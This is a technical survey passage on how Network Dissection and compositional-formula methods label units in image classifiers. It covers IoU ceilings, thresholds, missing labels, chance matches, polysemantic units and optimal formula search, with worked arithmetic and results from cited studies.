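The clearest before-and-after comparison concerns human actions. *Multi-Moments in Time* (2019) describes a ResNet-50 trained to recognise what is happening in short videos. The researchers took the middle frame from up to 500 videos for each action and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether the frame showed the action. Other workers then drew boxes around the regions that mattered most for recognising it. This produced a library of 67,468 images covering 549 actions. The researchers used it, both alone and combined with Broden, to label the 2,048 units in the network's last block.

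| Library | Units matched | Units unmatched | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden | 1,351 (66%) | 697 | 185 |
| Actions | 1,995 (97%) | 53 | 140 |
| Broden and actions | 2,023 (99%) | 25 | 211 |

With Broden alone, a third of the layer looked uninterpretable. Adding the action library left only 25 units unmatched. The number of words alone cannot explain the difference, because the action library has fewer than half as many words as Broden and matched far more units on its own.

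Adding actions also changed labels that had seemed satisfactory. The main label changed for 953 units. Even if that figure includes every unit that had no label before, at least 281 units must have switched from one label to another. Unit 2025, for example, went from "bubbly" to "surfing". Broden alone had matched 185 concepts. The combined library matched 211, of which 120 are actions and 91 come from Broden. About half of the Broden concepts that had matched units therefore lost all of them to actions.

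The new label has a higher IoU but is not obviously a better description. Pictures of surfing are full of white foam, so a unit that responds to foam would overlap with the surfing regions without representing surfing. An action label can also hide what a unit responds to in the picture. The same paper shows two units labeled "burning", one of which responds to smoke and the other to flames.

The jump from 66% to 99% also came from more than new vocabulary. The action library added tens of thousands of pictures, many from the same kind of video the network had learned from. Its words were close to the categories the network had to predict, and units near a classifier's output tend to match those categories. The paper acknowledges that this makes the increase unsurprising. In an early layer of the same network, where units respond to edges and textures, a list of actions would presumably have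 helped much less.

The 2025 paper with the Inception-v3 results continues the practice by including an action category in its table for a network trained on videos from the same project.

Medical scans are even further from Broden's photographs of rooms and streets. Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, applied Network Dissection to classifiers of chest X-rays with a library of just 14 concepts, including diseases, parts of the lungs and medical apparatus. With the usual cut-off of 0.04, they found 65 matched units in one network and 100 in a second, which had the same design but was trained with more weight on rare diseases. The second network was no better at diagnosis.

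Khakzar and colleagues did not label the same units with Broden, so their study has no Broden count to compare with. Their counts are also not comparable with those for photographs, because they calculated each score only over images that show the concept. A unit that fires for pneumonia would therefore not lose any score for also firing all over healthy lungs. Still, their study shows that training alone can change the number of matches, since it accounted for the difference between 65 and 100 units when the library and images were held fixed.

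*DeepMiner* (2018) interpreted a mammogram classifier without a library. It selected the 60 units that most often strongly influenced the classifier's output and showed a radiologist and a medical physicist the image patches that activated these units. At least one of the two recognised a medical phenomenon in 45 of the 60 units (75%). Lay raters could name almost the same share of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but they would hardly have had the words for these medical phenomena. The 60 units were not a random sample, so the share for the whole layer may be different.

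A specialist vocabulary is useful only if the network has learned the speciality. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) compares a general image model with one trained on mammograms, using both mammography terms and unrelated words. Mammography terms dominated the specialist model's labels. For one of its neurons, four of the five best-fitting concepts referred to breast implants, and four of the five images that activated it most contained them. The general model's labels tended to concern the environment and nature, even though all the mammography terms were available.

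## How the scoring rule limits which concepts can be found

A library with the right labels and plenty of suitable pictures can still miss a concept that a unit detects well. The highest IoU a unit can reach depends on how much of the picture area the concept covers, and for some concepts that maximum is below the 0.04 cut-off.

### Concepts too large or too small to match

Let $q$ be the share of pixels on which a unit fires and $f$ the share that a concept covers. The two masks cannot have more pixels in common than the smaller one contains, and their union cannot be smaller than the larger one. So

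$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(q,f)}{\max(q,f)}$$

Network Dissection sets $q$ to about 0.005 for every unit. To reach a score of 0.04, a concept must then cover between 0.04 × 0.005 = 0.0002 and 0.005 / 0.04 = 0.125 of the pixels. A concept that covers more than an eighth of the pixels, or fewer than one in 5,000, cannot match any unit, however well the unit detects it.

The lower limit probably excludes many objects. Broden takes its object labels from about 30,000 ADE and Pascal images. An object that fills 5% of each image containing it would have to appear in about 120 images to cover 0.0002 of the pixels, but Broden accepts concepts that appear in only ten. Even a unit that detected a rarer object perfectly would have to fire on 0.5% of positions, so nearly all of its firing would be outside the object.

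Colours have the opposite problem because they cover too many pixels. A program gives every pixel in Broden one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9.1% of the pixels. A unit that fired only on a colour of that size would score at most 0.005 / 0.091, or 0.055. It would go unmatched if slightly more than a quarter of its firing fell on other colours. No unit can match a colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, as grey or brown might in photographs of rooms.

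A smaller concept can also replace a colour as a unit's label. Suppose that green covers 9.1% of the pixels and grass covers 2%, and that a unit fires only on green things. It scores 0.055 for "green". If 30% of its firing is on grass, it scores 0.064 for "grass", so it is labelled "grass". This may partly explain why raters accepted only 44% of the library's labels for colour units in AlexNet's first layer.

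The same arithmetic gives the ceilings for other categories. The values in the table hold if each concept in a category covers an equal share of the labelled pixels and a unit fires as often on that category's images as on the rest.

| Category | Share covered by the average concept | Ceiling when units fire on 0.5% | Ceiling when units fire on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours (11) | 9.1% | 0.055 | 0.11 |
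| Textures (47) | 2.1% | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Scenes (468) | 0.21% | 0.43 | 0.21 |

Actual scores will usually be much lower than the maximum possible score. To reach the maximum for a scene, for example, a unit would have to fire at every position in every image of that scene.

The assumption about firing rates matters most for textures. Network Dissection sets the threshold using all the images but scores a texture only over images that have a texture label, so $q$ must be measured on those images. About 6,600 of the library's more than 59,000 images have one. A unit that fired only on these images would fire on at least 4.5% of their pixels. A unit that responded mainly to rooms might fire on less than 0.085% of those pixels, too few to reach a score of 0.04 for an average texture. Colours need no such correction, because every image has colour labels.

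### What a looser threshold changes

In 2020, Bau and colleagues raised the share of firing positions to 1%, which doubled both limits: a concept had to cover at least 0.04% of the pixels and at most 25%. The highest possible score for a colour with average coverage rose to 0.11. Eight of the eleven colours matched at least one unit in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, and some of those matches might have been impossible with the 2017 share.

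The formula also explains the "brown" labels that Zhou and colleagues found for their painting and horse units at loose thresholds. If units fire on 4% of positions, the upper limit on concept size disappears. An average colour can then score at most 0.44, while a horse class that covered 0.5% of the pixels would score at most 0.125. At 0.25%, the tightest threshold they tried, an average colour could score at most 0.028, which is too low to count as a match.

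No single threshold suits every concept, because the highest possible score is 1 only if the unit fires on exactly as many pixels as the concept covers. There is still good reason to keep the threshold high, because many units respond weakly to all sorts of things. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, studied a neuron labelled "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a road. It was active for 96% of the pictures that showed one, but also for 85% of those that did not. Counting only activity above 40% of the neuron's maximum reduced the 85% to 20%.

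A high threshold also discards information. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a ResNet18 unit that Network Dissection labels "car". The unit's IoU for "ocean" is 0, yet ocean pictures are among those with the highest average activation. The unit is probably moderately active across the whole picture without reaching its top 0.5% of activations.

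### Partial firing and coarse maps

A unit can fail to match because it fires in too many other places or because it covers too little of the concept. Let $p$ be the share of the unit's firing that falls on the concept, and $r$ the share of the concept's pixels that the unit covers. If the masks have $I$ pixels in common, the unit's mask has $I/p$ pixels and the concept's has $I/r$. Their union is $I/p + I/r - I$, so

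$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1}{1/p + 1/r - 1}$$

The names for these quantities vary between papers. Oikarinen and colleagues call $p$ "recall" and $r$ "precision" because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's firing. Dalal and colleagues treat the firing as a prediction of the label, so they call $p$ "precision" and $r$ "recall". *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) has similar measures to $p$ and $r$, named "activation coverage" and "detection accuracy" respectively.

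IoU can never exceed the smaller of $p$ and $r$. Suppose a unit fires only on dogs' noses, which make up 3% of the dog pixels. Then $p$ is 1, and $r$ and the IoU are both 0.03, so the unit is not matched with "dog" even though it fires only on dogs.

Coarse activation maps reduce $p$ for small objects. Each value in VGG-16's last convolutional layer corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. If a unit fires on the one block that contains an 8 by 8 pixel door handle, about a quarter of its firing falls on the handle, and the IoU for that picture is about 0.25. On a 7 by 7 map, which many deeper networks produce, the blocks are 32 pixels wide and the IoU drops to about 0.06. Interpolation changes these figures somewhat but cannot add the missing detail.

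Zhou and colleagues warn that the enlarged map may also be off by a few pixels, because a unit's response need not be centred in its receptive field. If a mask has the exact size and shape of a 16-by-16-pixel object but is four pixels too low and four too far right, the IoU is 0.39 instead of 1.

### The airplane unit

Bau and colleagues found that unit 150 in VGG-16, an airplane detector, had an IoU of only 0.09 but a balanced accuracy of 85.6% on ImageNet. Partial firing may help explain this difference. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on airplane pictures and on all other pictures, so a unit that fires only on an airplane's tail can score very well despite a low IoU.

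The threshold probably lowers the IoU too. Only five of the 365 scene classes in the pictures used for scoring relate to aviation. If airplanes filled a fifth of every picture in those classes and appeared in no others, they would cover 0.27% of the pixels. The unit fires on 1% of pixels, and a perfect airplane detector that also fired on 1% would score 0.27, three times the unit's 0.09. On the same assumptions, the unit covers about 38% of the airplane pixels, and about 10% of its firing falls on airplanes, compared with 27% for the perfect detector.

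The 85.6% score makes the unit look more reliable than it is, because balanced accuracy ignores how rare airplanes are. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If the unit had the same error rate on pictures with and without airplanes, 14.4% of those without would pass the test, and only about 1% of the pictures that passed would show an airplane. The unit does detect airplanes, but its firing is weak evidence that a random photograph contains one.

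The masks are another source of error, because the segmentation model that drew them had a mean IoU of only 0.234 for objects. An imperfect mask usually lowers a good unit's score. The model was trained specifically to outline objects, yet its average is below the IoU of about 0.3 that the best units reach, which Freiesleben criticizes as low. That average covers many classes, though, and much higher scores are possible. Bykov and colleagues found an average IoU of 0.84 for the output neurons of an object-detection network.

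### Things the annotators did not mark

If a unit fires on an unmarked dog, the pixels where it fires count as errors. The missing label lowers $p$ but leaves $r$ roughly unchanged if the unit responds to marked and unmarked dogs alike.

The effect of missing labels depends on the unit. For a unit like the airplane unit, with $p$ at about 10% and $r$ at about 38%, the score would fall from 0.09 to 0.048 if annotators had missed half of the objects it responds to. If they had missed 60%, the score would fall to 0.039 and the unit would have no match. A unit with the same initial score that fired only on the concept, but covered 9% of it, would still score about 0.08 with half of the labels missing.

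Dalal and colleagues found the ADE20K annotations too incomplete for their study, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to add missing labels to 1,050 images.

Merging collections can create larger gaps in the labels. In Broden, an object's score covers every image that has any object label, including images from a collection whose annotators never marked that object. ADE20K contributes about twice as many of these images as Pascal. If only Pascal's annotators marked an object, and it was equally common in both collections, about two thirds of its appearances would have no label. This could happen to buses, which ADE20K calls "autobus", unless the two names were merged as synonyms.

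### Testing the measure itself

Given these problems, IoU may not be the right measure. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 measures using two tests, each of which makes a good label worse.

The Missing Labels Test deletes a random half of the concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds labels to random inputs until the concept is about twice as large, which makes it too broad. Both changes should lower the score. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that matched their concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of the units in every version of the tests.

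The table shows the five measures that passed and three of the failures, with the percentage of real units whose score fell.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
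| AUC (how reliably positives rank above negatives) | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Recall ($p$ alone) | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |

IoU passes because its formula includes both $p$ and $r$. For a perfect unit, deleting half of the labels reduces $p$ to 0.5, and doubling them reduces $r$ to 0.5. Either change lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5. Recall depends only on $p$, so extra labels cannot lower it.

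Most failures come from rare concepts. In the simulations, every measure except recall passed the Extra Labels Test for units active on more than 10% of inputs. For units active less often, measures such as AUC could hardly distinguish the perfect label from one far too broad. Network Dissection's units fire on 0.5% of positions, so it needs a measure that works for rare concepts. The kind of balanced accuracy that gave the airplane unit a good score failed the Missing Labels Test because its scores fell for only 64.2% of real units.

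IoU's ceiling remains even if it passes the tests, because the tests use simulated units that fire exactly where their concept is present. For these units, $q$ equals $f$, so a score of 1 is possible. Network Dissection instead fixes $q$ in advance. A perfect unit for an average colour then scores 0.055, and deleting half of the colour's labels would lower its score only to 0.052. IoU would technically pass with this small drop. The tests also don't compare concepts of different sizes or check whether 0.04 is a sensible cut-off.

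In a separate experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose correct labels they knew, such as those in a classifier's output layer, and checked how well each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. A perfect ranking scores 1. Correlation did best with 0.877, followed by cosine similarity with 0.867 and AUPRC with 0.841. IoU and F1 tied at 0.814 because they always put labels in the same order. IoU scored lower than the other three even though the researchers had tuned its threshold on a sample of the neurons. They think this is likely because reducing activity to "on" or "off" loses information, and one threshold rarely works well for all neurons.

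Bykov and colleagues found a much larger gap when they compared Network Dissection with INVERT, their own method, which uses a form of AUC and needs only image labels. On the output neurons of three ImageNet classifiers, Network Dissection found the right class for about 19%, and INVERT found it for 73% to 87%. On two segmentation networks, whose output neurons outline objects, Network Dissection was right about 95% of the time and INVERT was at most four percentage points better.

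The threshold probably explains much of the difference. An ImageNet output neuron gives one value for the whole picture, and the test used 20,000 pictures of 1,000 classes, or about 20 per class. If the threshold counts the neuron as active on its top 0.5% of pictures, at least 80 of those 100 pictures show a different class. A similar class whose objects fill more of the picture can then easily get a higher IoU than the correct one.

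INVERT's success is consistent with the failure of AUC in the tests. The form of AUC it uses failed the Missing Labels Test, which means that it favours labels that are too narrow. Bykov and colleagues also found that the highest scores usually went to a single ImageNet class, and they added a minimum concept size to counter this. The bias does no harm for an output neuron, because a single class is the right answer there, but it could do harm for a unit in the middle of a network.

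### Matches that arise by chance

The scoring rule labels each unit with the concept that scores highest out of 1,197. Labelling a layer of 256 units therefore takes more than 300,000 comparisons, and some of the highest scores could be due to chance.

The ceiling gives some protection. If $t$ is the cut-off, rearranging the definition of IoU shows how concentrated a unit's firing must be to produce a match:

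$$\frac{p}{f} \ge \frac{t}{1+t}\left(\frac{1}{q}+\frac{1}{f}\right)$$

The left side is how many times more often the unit fires on the concept than on pixels in general. With a cut-off of 0.04 and a unit that fires on 0.5% of pixels, this ratio must be at least 8 for any concept to match. The minimum rises to about 15 for a concept that covers 0.5% of pixels, and to 200 for the smallest concepts that can match at all. Random firing would rarely be so concentrated. Concepts with very few pictures may be an exception, because a unit's firing tends to come in clumps. With the looser threshold used in 2020, the minimum of 8 falls to 4.

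Some measurements by Bykov and colleagues support this. They paired the output neurons of two networks with randomly chosen wrong concepts. The average IoU was 0.0077 for the first network and 0.0007 for the second, with standard deviations of 0.0046 and 0.0007. If such scores were normally distributed, the highest of 1,197 scores would typically be a little over three standard deviations above the average, or about 0.023 for the first network and 0.003 for the second. Real scores are probably more uneven, because concepts such as beds and pillows appear together, so the highest scores may exceed these estimates.

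Untrained networks offer another check on whether matches arise by luck, because their units have not learned anything. Bau and colleagues followed an AlexNet through training and saw object and part detectors begin to emerge in the last convolutional layer at about 10,000 iterations, after some 2.6 million images, counting repeats. If luck produced many of these matches, they should have been present before training. This check is less informative for colours and textures, since a filter with random weights can respond to a colour or an edge.

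Randomly rotating AlexNet's last convolutional layer removed 80% of the matched concepts. Across all categories together, then, at most roughly a fifth of the original number can come from just testing 256 directions against a long list of concepts. Some of the matches that remained after the rotation are probably genuine, because a mixture of trained units still carries what they learned.

Chance matches become a greater concern as the list of possible labels grows. Bykov and colleagues labelled units in a middle layer of a ResNet18 with one concept, then with combinations of two and three. The average IoU for the same units rose from 0.012 to 0.019 and then to 0.024. But the labels barely improved at predicting which pictures would activate the units. Their AUC went from 0.555 to 0.573 and then to 0.571, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

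INVERT reports whether a label is statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 level, but about 74 of the 1,473 concepts in its ImageNet vocabulary would pass by chance for a unit that responded to none of them. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a guarantee that the chosen concept fits the unit well, and accounts for the number of candidates by dividing the permitted probability of error among them. For Broden's 1,197 concepts, an overall level of 0.05 becomes about 0.00004 for each. This correction accounts for chance in the choice of pictures, but it doesn't help distinguish a unit that detects grass from one that detects green if pictures that contain one nearly always contain the other.

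## Units whose pattern is broader, narrower or more mixed than any label

A unit may also match weakly, or not at all, because it responds to something slightly different from every concept in the library. Its pattern can be narrower or broader than the nearest label, or a mixture of several concepts.

### Narrower and broader patterns

The IoU of two masks is at most the smaller area divided by the larger. A unit reaches that limit if it fires on exactly the pixels that show its pattern, and the pattern either lies entirely inside a labelled concept or covers all of one.

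A unit that fires only on dogs' heads scores 0.20 for "dog" if heads make up 20% of all dog pixels. Broden also has the label "head", which covers heads of every kind. If dogs account for 15% of those pixels, the unit scores 0.15 for "head". It therefore gets the label "dog", with a score five times the cut-off, and the label wrongly suggests that the unit also responds to bodies and tails.

A unit that fires on all animals has the opposite problem, because Broden does not label cat pixels "animal". If cats make up 10% of the animal pixels, the unit scores 0.10 for "cat", and it will be labelled a cat detector unless another species covers more pixels. Network Dissection's fixed threshold, which lets a unit fire on only 0.5% of pixels, lowers the score slightly. If animals cover 2% of all pixels, the unit can cover at most a quarter of them, and its score for "cat" drops to about 0.08.

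Both units still get a label. A difference in breadth alone would leave a unit unlabeled only if its pattern were less than a twenty-fifth the size of the nearest concept, or more than twenty-five times as large. Differences in breadth therefore produce misleading labels more often than missing ones.

Finding out that a "dog" unit responds specifically to dog heads requires pictures of dogs that barely activate it. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) adds such pictures to the labelling process by giving an image-captioning model both pictures that activate a unit strongly and similar pictures that activate it weakly. Descriptions based only on the strongly activating pictures tend to be too general.

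### Mixtures

Some units, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) describe one in a late layer of Inception-v3. Of the 100 pictures that activated it most strongly, most showed apples or sports scenes, and three showed net-like patterns.

If a unit fires on exactly $k$ separate concepts of equal area, it scores $1/k$ for each of them. For example, a unit that fires on both apples and sports could score 0.5 for each. A unit would have to combine 25 concepts before its score fell to 0.04, so mixing concepts will seldom be enough by itself to leave a unit unmatched.

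Real units also fire outside their concepts and miss parts of them. Let $p$ be the share of a unit's firing that falls on any of its $k$ concepts, divided equally among them, and let $r$ be the share of each concept's pixels that it covers. The score for any one concept is then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1}{k/p + 1/r - 1}$$

| Localisation | 1 concept | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ($p$ = 1, $r$ = 1) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
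| Half right ($p$ = 0.5, $r$ = 0.5) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Like the airplane unit ($p$ = 0.10, $r$ = 0.38) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The last row uses the rough values worked out earlier for VGG-16's airplane unit, a good detector by most standards. A unit that was just as precise but whose firing was split among three concepts would not match any label.

Whether a unit counts as mixed also depends on how finely its pictures are grouped. O'Mahony and colleagues grouped each unit's pictures by how similarly the layer responded to them. One unit's pictures split into general underwater scenes and scuba divers, but a looser setting merged them into one underwater group. Another unit, which fired for elliptical shapes in many kinds of object, formed one group. Broden has no shape words, so a list of that unit's best labels would probably look like a jumble of round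 objects.

### Formulas instead of single labels

One remedy is to let a label combine several concepts, as Mu and Andreas (2020) did in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* with three logical operators. AND keeps the pixels that two concepts share, OR keeps the pixels in either, and NOT keeps the pixels outside a concept. The dog-head unit could then be labeled "dog AND head", and the label for the apple-and-sports unit could join its two halves with OR.

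Trying every formula would take too long, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search, which extends only the most promising candidates:

1. Score every single concept, as Network Dissection does, and keep the ten best.
2. Combine each of these with every concept in the library, using each operator, and score the results.
3. Keep the ten best formulas and repeat until they reach the maximum length.

Mu and Andreas applied the search to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places. They used ADE20K's images, which have 1,105 of Broden's concepts. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten, an increase of 68%, and longer formulas added little. (The labels that La Rosa and Gilpin gave the bird classifier's units were formulas of this kind, some of them built from machine-made masks.)

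One unit was labeled "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. A longer formula, which added pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields, scored 0.17. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general. Another unit's formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

Mu and Andreas also inspected a random sample of 128 units and their ten-concept formulas by eye. They judged that 88 units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination and that the other 40 (31%) fired for at least some unrelated things. The 88 meaningful units were of three kinds:

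- 50 had formulas whose words belong together, such as kinds of tower.
- 28 responded to something that looks alike but has no common name in the formula. One had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and Mu and Andreas concluded that it detects vertical rails.
- 10 detected a narrower version of a library concept, like the unit for water that isn't blue.

The paper's appendix lists units in numerical order. Of the first 33, nine match no single concept, scoring below the 0.04 threshold, but all nine pass it with a formula of three concepts. Mu and Andreas marked four of the nine as mixtures, three as visual patterns without a common name, and two as ordinary groups of related things. Five of the nine are shown here.

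| Best single concept | Best formula of up to three concepts | What Mu and Andreas saw |
|---|---|---|
| river (0.035) | river OR bridge OR rope bridge (0.066) | bridges, possibly over water |
| boxing ring (0.038) | boxing ring OR corral OR indoor bleachers (0.061) | fences and horizontal lines |
| cockpit (0.032) | cockpit OR wave OR viaduct (0.054) | dome-like things |
| indoor ice rink (0.031) | ice rink OR basketball court OR martial arts gym (0.064) | a mixture of gyms, windmills and other things |
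| courthouse (0.025) | courthouse OR throne room OR ballroom (0.049) | a mixture of columns and chandeliers |

At least seven other units among the 33 also responded to a mixture of concepts but had passed the 0.04 threshold with a single concept. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a mixed unit loses its match only if it also localises its concepts loosely.

Formulas also separate units that had shared a label. "Pool table" was the best single concept for 15 of the 512 units. With three concepts, two units in the layer had "pool table OR arcade machine OR slot machine" and two had "pool table OR golf course OR fairway", so some probably respond to games rooms and others to smooth green surfaces. Only 42% of the single-concept labels belonged to just one unit, compared with 97% of the three-concept formulas. Some of that rise is to be expected, because there are billions of possible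 three-concept formulas and even two very similar units are unlikely to get the same one.

### Does a higher score mean a better description?

A search that selects formulas by IoU is expected to reach a higher IoU when it can use longer formulas. Allowing them cannot lower the best IoU, because the search keeps a shorter formula unless a longer one has a higher IoU.

It is easy to work out how little an extra concept has to contribute. Suppose a formula and a unit's mask have $I$ pixels in common and a union of $U$ pixels. Adding "OR C" brings in $a$ more pixels on which the unit fires and $b$ on which it does not. The score becomes $(I+a)/(U+b)$, which is an improvement whenever

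$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{I}{U}$$

At the mean single-concept score of 0.059, adding a concept raises the score if the unit fires on more than about 5.6% of the added pixels. That threshold is low, though still eleven times the 0.5% of pixels on which the unit fires overall. Exclusions raise the score much more easily, because "AND NOT C" helps whenever the unit fires on less than 5.6% of the pixels removed. Nearly any concept unrelated to the unit qualifies if it overlaps the formula at all. One unit's score rose from 0.058 to 0.060 when its formula grew from three terms to ten. Of the seven new terms, five were exclusions and one repeated "microwave".

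Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, tested the formulas using detection accuracy, the share of images containing the labelled thing in which the unit fires on at least part of it. Three-concept formulas scored higher than single concepts on IoU for at least 99.8% of units in each of four networks. They scored higher on detection accuracy for 43% of units in ResNet-18 and DenseNet-161, 45% in ResNet-50 and 61% in AlexNet.

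Despite these results, the other half of the formulas may still describe what the units respond to. Detection accuracy doesn't count what a unit fires on outside the label, so it favours narrow labels. If a unit detects apples in 90% of pictures and sports pitches in 60%, adding pitches to the label lowers the score, even though the unit responds to both. Makinwa and colleagues also argue that their measure is more closely related to how often the network classifies pictures correctly. But Mu and Andreas found that the correlation between IoU and accuracy was 0.31 in their scene classifier and −0.60 in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. How well a label fits a unit therefore seems to be separate from how useful the unit is.

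*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, by La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, gives more telling figures. In a ResNet-18, single labels accounted for an average of 14% of a unit's firing, and three-concept formulas accounted for 15%. The share of the labelled pixels that the unit covered rose from 15% to 18%. These gains are small given that IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.08. The likely explanation is that single labels are often much too broad or much too narrow for the unit, and either mismatch lowers IoU. Consistent with this, both shares varied far less between units with formulas than with single labels. Formulas therefore usefully correct a label's breadth, but about 85% of the average unit's firing still falls outside the description.

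The best evidence that some formulas are right comes from photographs not used in the search, which Mu and Andreas edited to test what the formulas implied. The unit for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the prediction "swimming hole", and colouring the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto" in several networks. Another unit contributes to "clean room" but also detects igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room". These are selected examples, and some edits worked only at certain sizes and positions.

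### Weaker activity

Network Dissection and the method of Mu and Andreas use only the top 0.5% of a unit's values. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) warn in *CoSy* that the most strongly activating images show just the tail of a unit's behaviour. To cover more than the top values, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco sorted all of a unit's non-zero values into five ranges with a clustering algorithm and searched for a separate three-concept formula for each range.

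In many units, weaker activity marked a more general concept than stronger activity did. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activity rose. Weaker activity also tended to surround the object that the strongest activity marked. But another unit responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels of activity. In language models, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) similarly reports that different concepts tend to occupy different parts of a single neuron's activity range.

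The lowest ranges need separate treatment, as the results for ResNet-18 show.

| Range | Average IoU | Formulas that were default labels | Predictions changed by masking the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

The weakest activation range has by far the highest IoU and the least informative formulas. Most are lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across units. La Rosa and colleagues call these default labels because units in an untrained network get them in all five ranges.

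The reason lies in the scoring rule. If a range takes in a share $q$ of the pixels at random, and a formula covers a share $f$, the expected score is about

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1}{1/q + 1/f - 1}$$

This always increases with $f$, so when activity is random the search picks the three concepts that together cover the most pixels, which in photographs are colours. If a range takes in a random third of all pixels, a formula that covers 54% of all pixels would score 0.26, close to the real average of 0.27. This effect is negligible for the top 0.5% of values.

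Default labels are associated with near-zero activity, even when that activity isn't the lowest-ranked. In a DenseNet-161 layer where values can be negative, near-zero activity falls in the middle range, and 95% of the formulas for that range were default labels. Such activity isn't necessarily irrelevant, since masking even the weakest range changed nearly a tenth of ResNet-18's predictions (last column of the table).

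When La Rosa and colleagues included all five activity ranges, they judged about 85% of 128 units to be polysemantic, compared with the 31% Mu and Andreas found for the strongest activity. Most of that increase may come from more chances to find something unrelated. If each of five ranges independently had a 31% chance of containing a mixture, 84% of units would have at least one mixed range. La Rosa and colleagues describe their judgements as subjective.

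### Searching every formula

A beam search can miss the best formula because it extends only the candidates on its shortlist. "Dog AND head" might be the best formula, but the search will not find it if neither "dog" nor "head" makes the first shortlist. Broden has roughly 15 billion possible formulas of up to three concepts, and an ordinary beam search scores about 54,000 of them for each unit.

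La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, present an algorithm that searches the whole space of formulas. For each partial formula, it calculates upper and lower limits on the score that any extension could reach. It discards a partial formula when its upper limit is below a score that some other formula is guaranteed to reach, and stops when no remaining candidate could score higher. Most of the saving comes from these discards. The search took about 96 minutes per unit on ResNet-18 with Broden, almost the same as an unguided beam search.

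Comparing the two methods across whole layers showed how often the beam search failed to find the optimal formula. The average scores cover only the units on which the two methods disagreed.

| Network | Units with a non-optimal formula | Average IoU, beam search | Average IoU, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

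The beam search thus often missed the optimal formula in some networks, but the average difference in score was always small. In 17% of the disagreements in ResNet-18 and 27% in DenseNet-161, the two formulas had identical scores and differed only in how they joined the same concepts. One beam-search formula was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No picture in the dataset shows that combination, so nothing supports that reading. The optimal search applied the exclusion only to flowers.

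Formulas with very different meanings can have nearly the same score. For one ResNet-18 unit, the beam search returned "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", which scored 0.0435, while the optimal formula, "pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool", scored 0.0466. For another unit, "butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat" scored 0.0687, and the optimal formula, "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop", scored 0.0691. A difference of 0.0004 is weak evidence that the second unit responds to pink mountains and not to meat, since the guarantee of optimality covers only the score on one set of annotated pictures. When several formulas have such similar scores, a list of the top few would be more informative than the best one alone.

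The optimal search is most useful for units that still have no match, because it rules out a poor search as the reason. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that when even the best formula scores below 0.04, the activity may carry little information or represent something too complex for the permitted formulas.

### Patterns that no formula describes

Both searches build a formula by adding one concept at a time to the end, so neither can produce "(dog AND head) OR (car AND wheel)", which joins two pairs. Mu and Andreas also left out relations such as "above" and "below".

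Allowing longer and more flexible formulas would remove the first restriction, but AND, OR and NOT still cannot separate pixels that have exactly the same labels. A formula must include or leave out each group of identically labelled pixels as a whole. If a unit never fires on more than a share $s$ of any group, no formula can score above $s$. For example, a unit might fire only on the left edges of doors, which make up 3% of the pixels labelled "door" and "white" and the same share of doors in other colours. No formula can isolate those edges, so the unit's score stays at or below 0.03.

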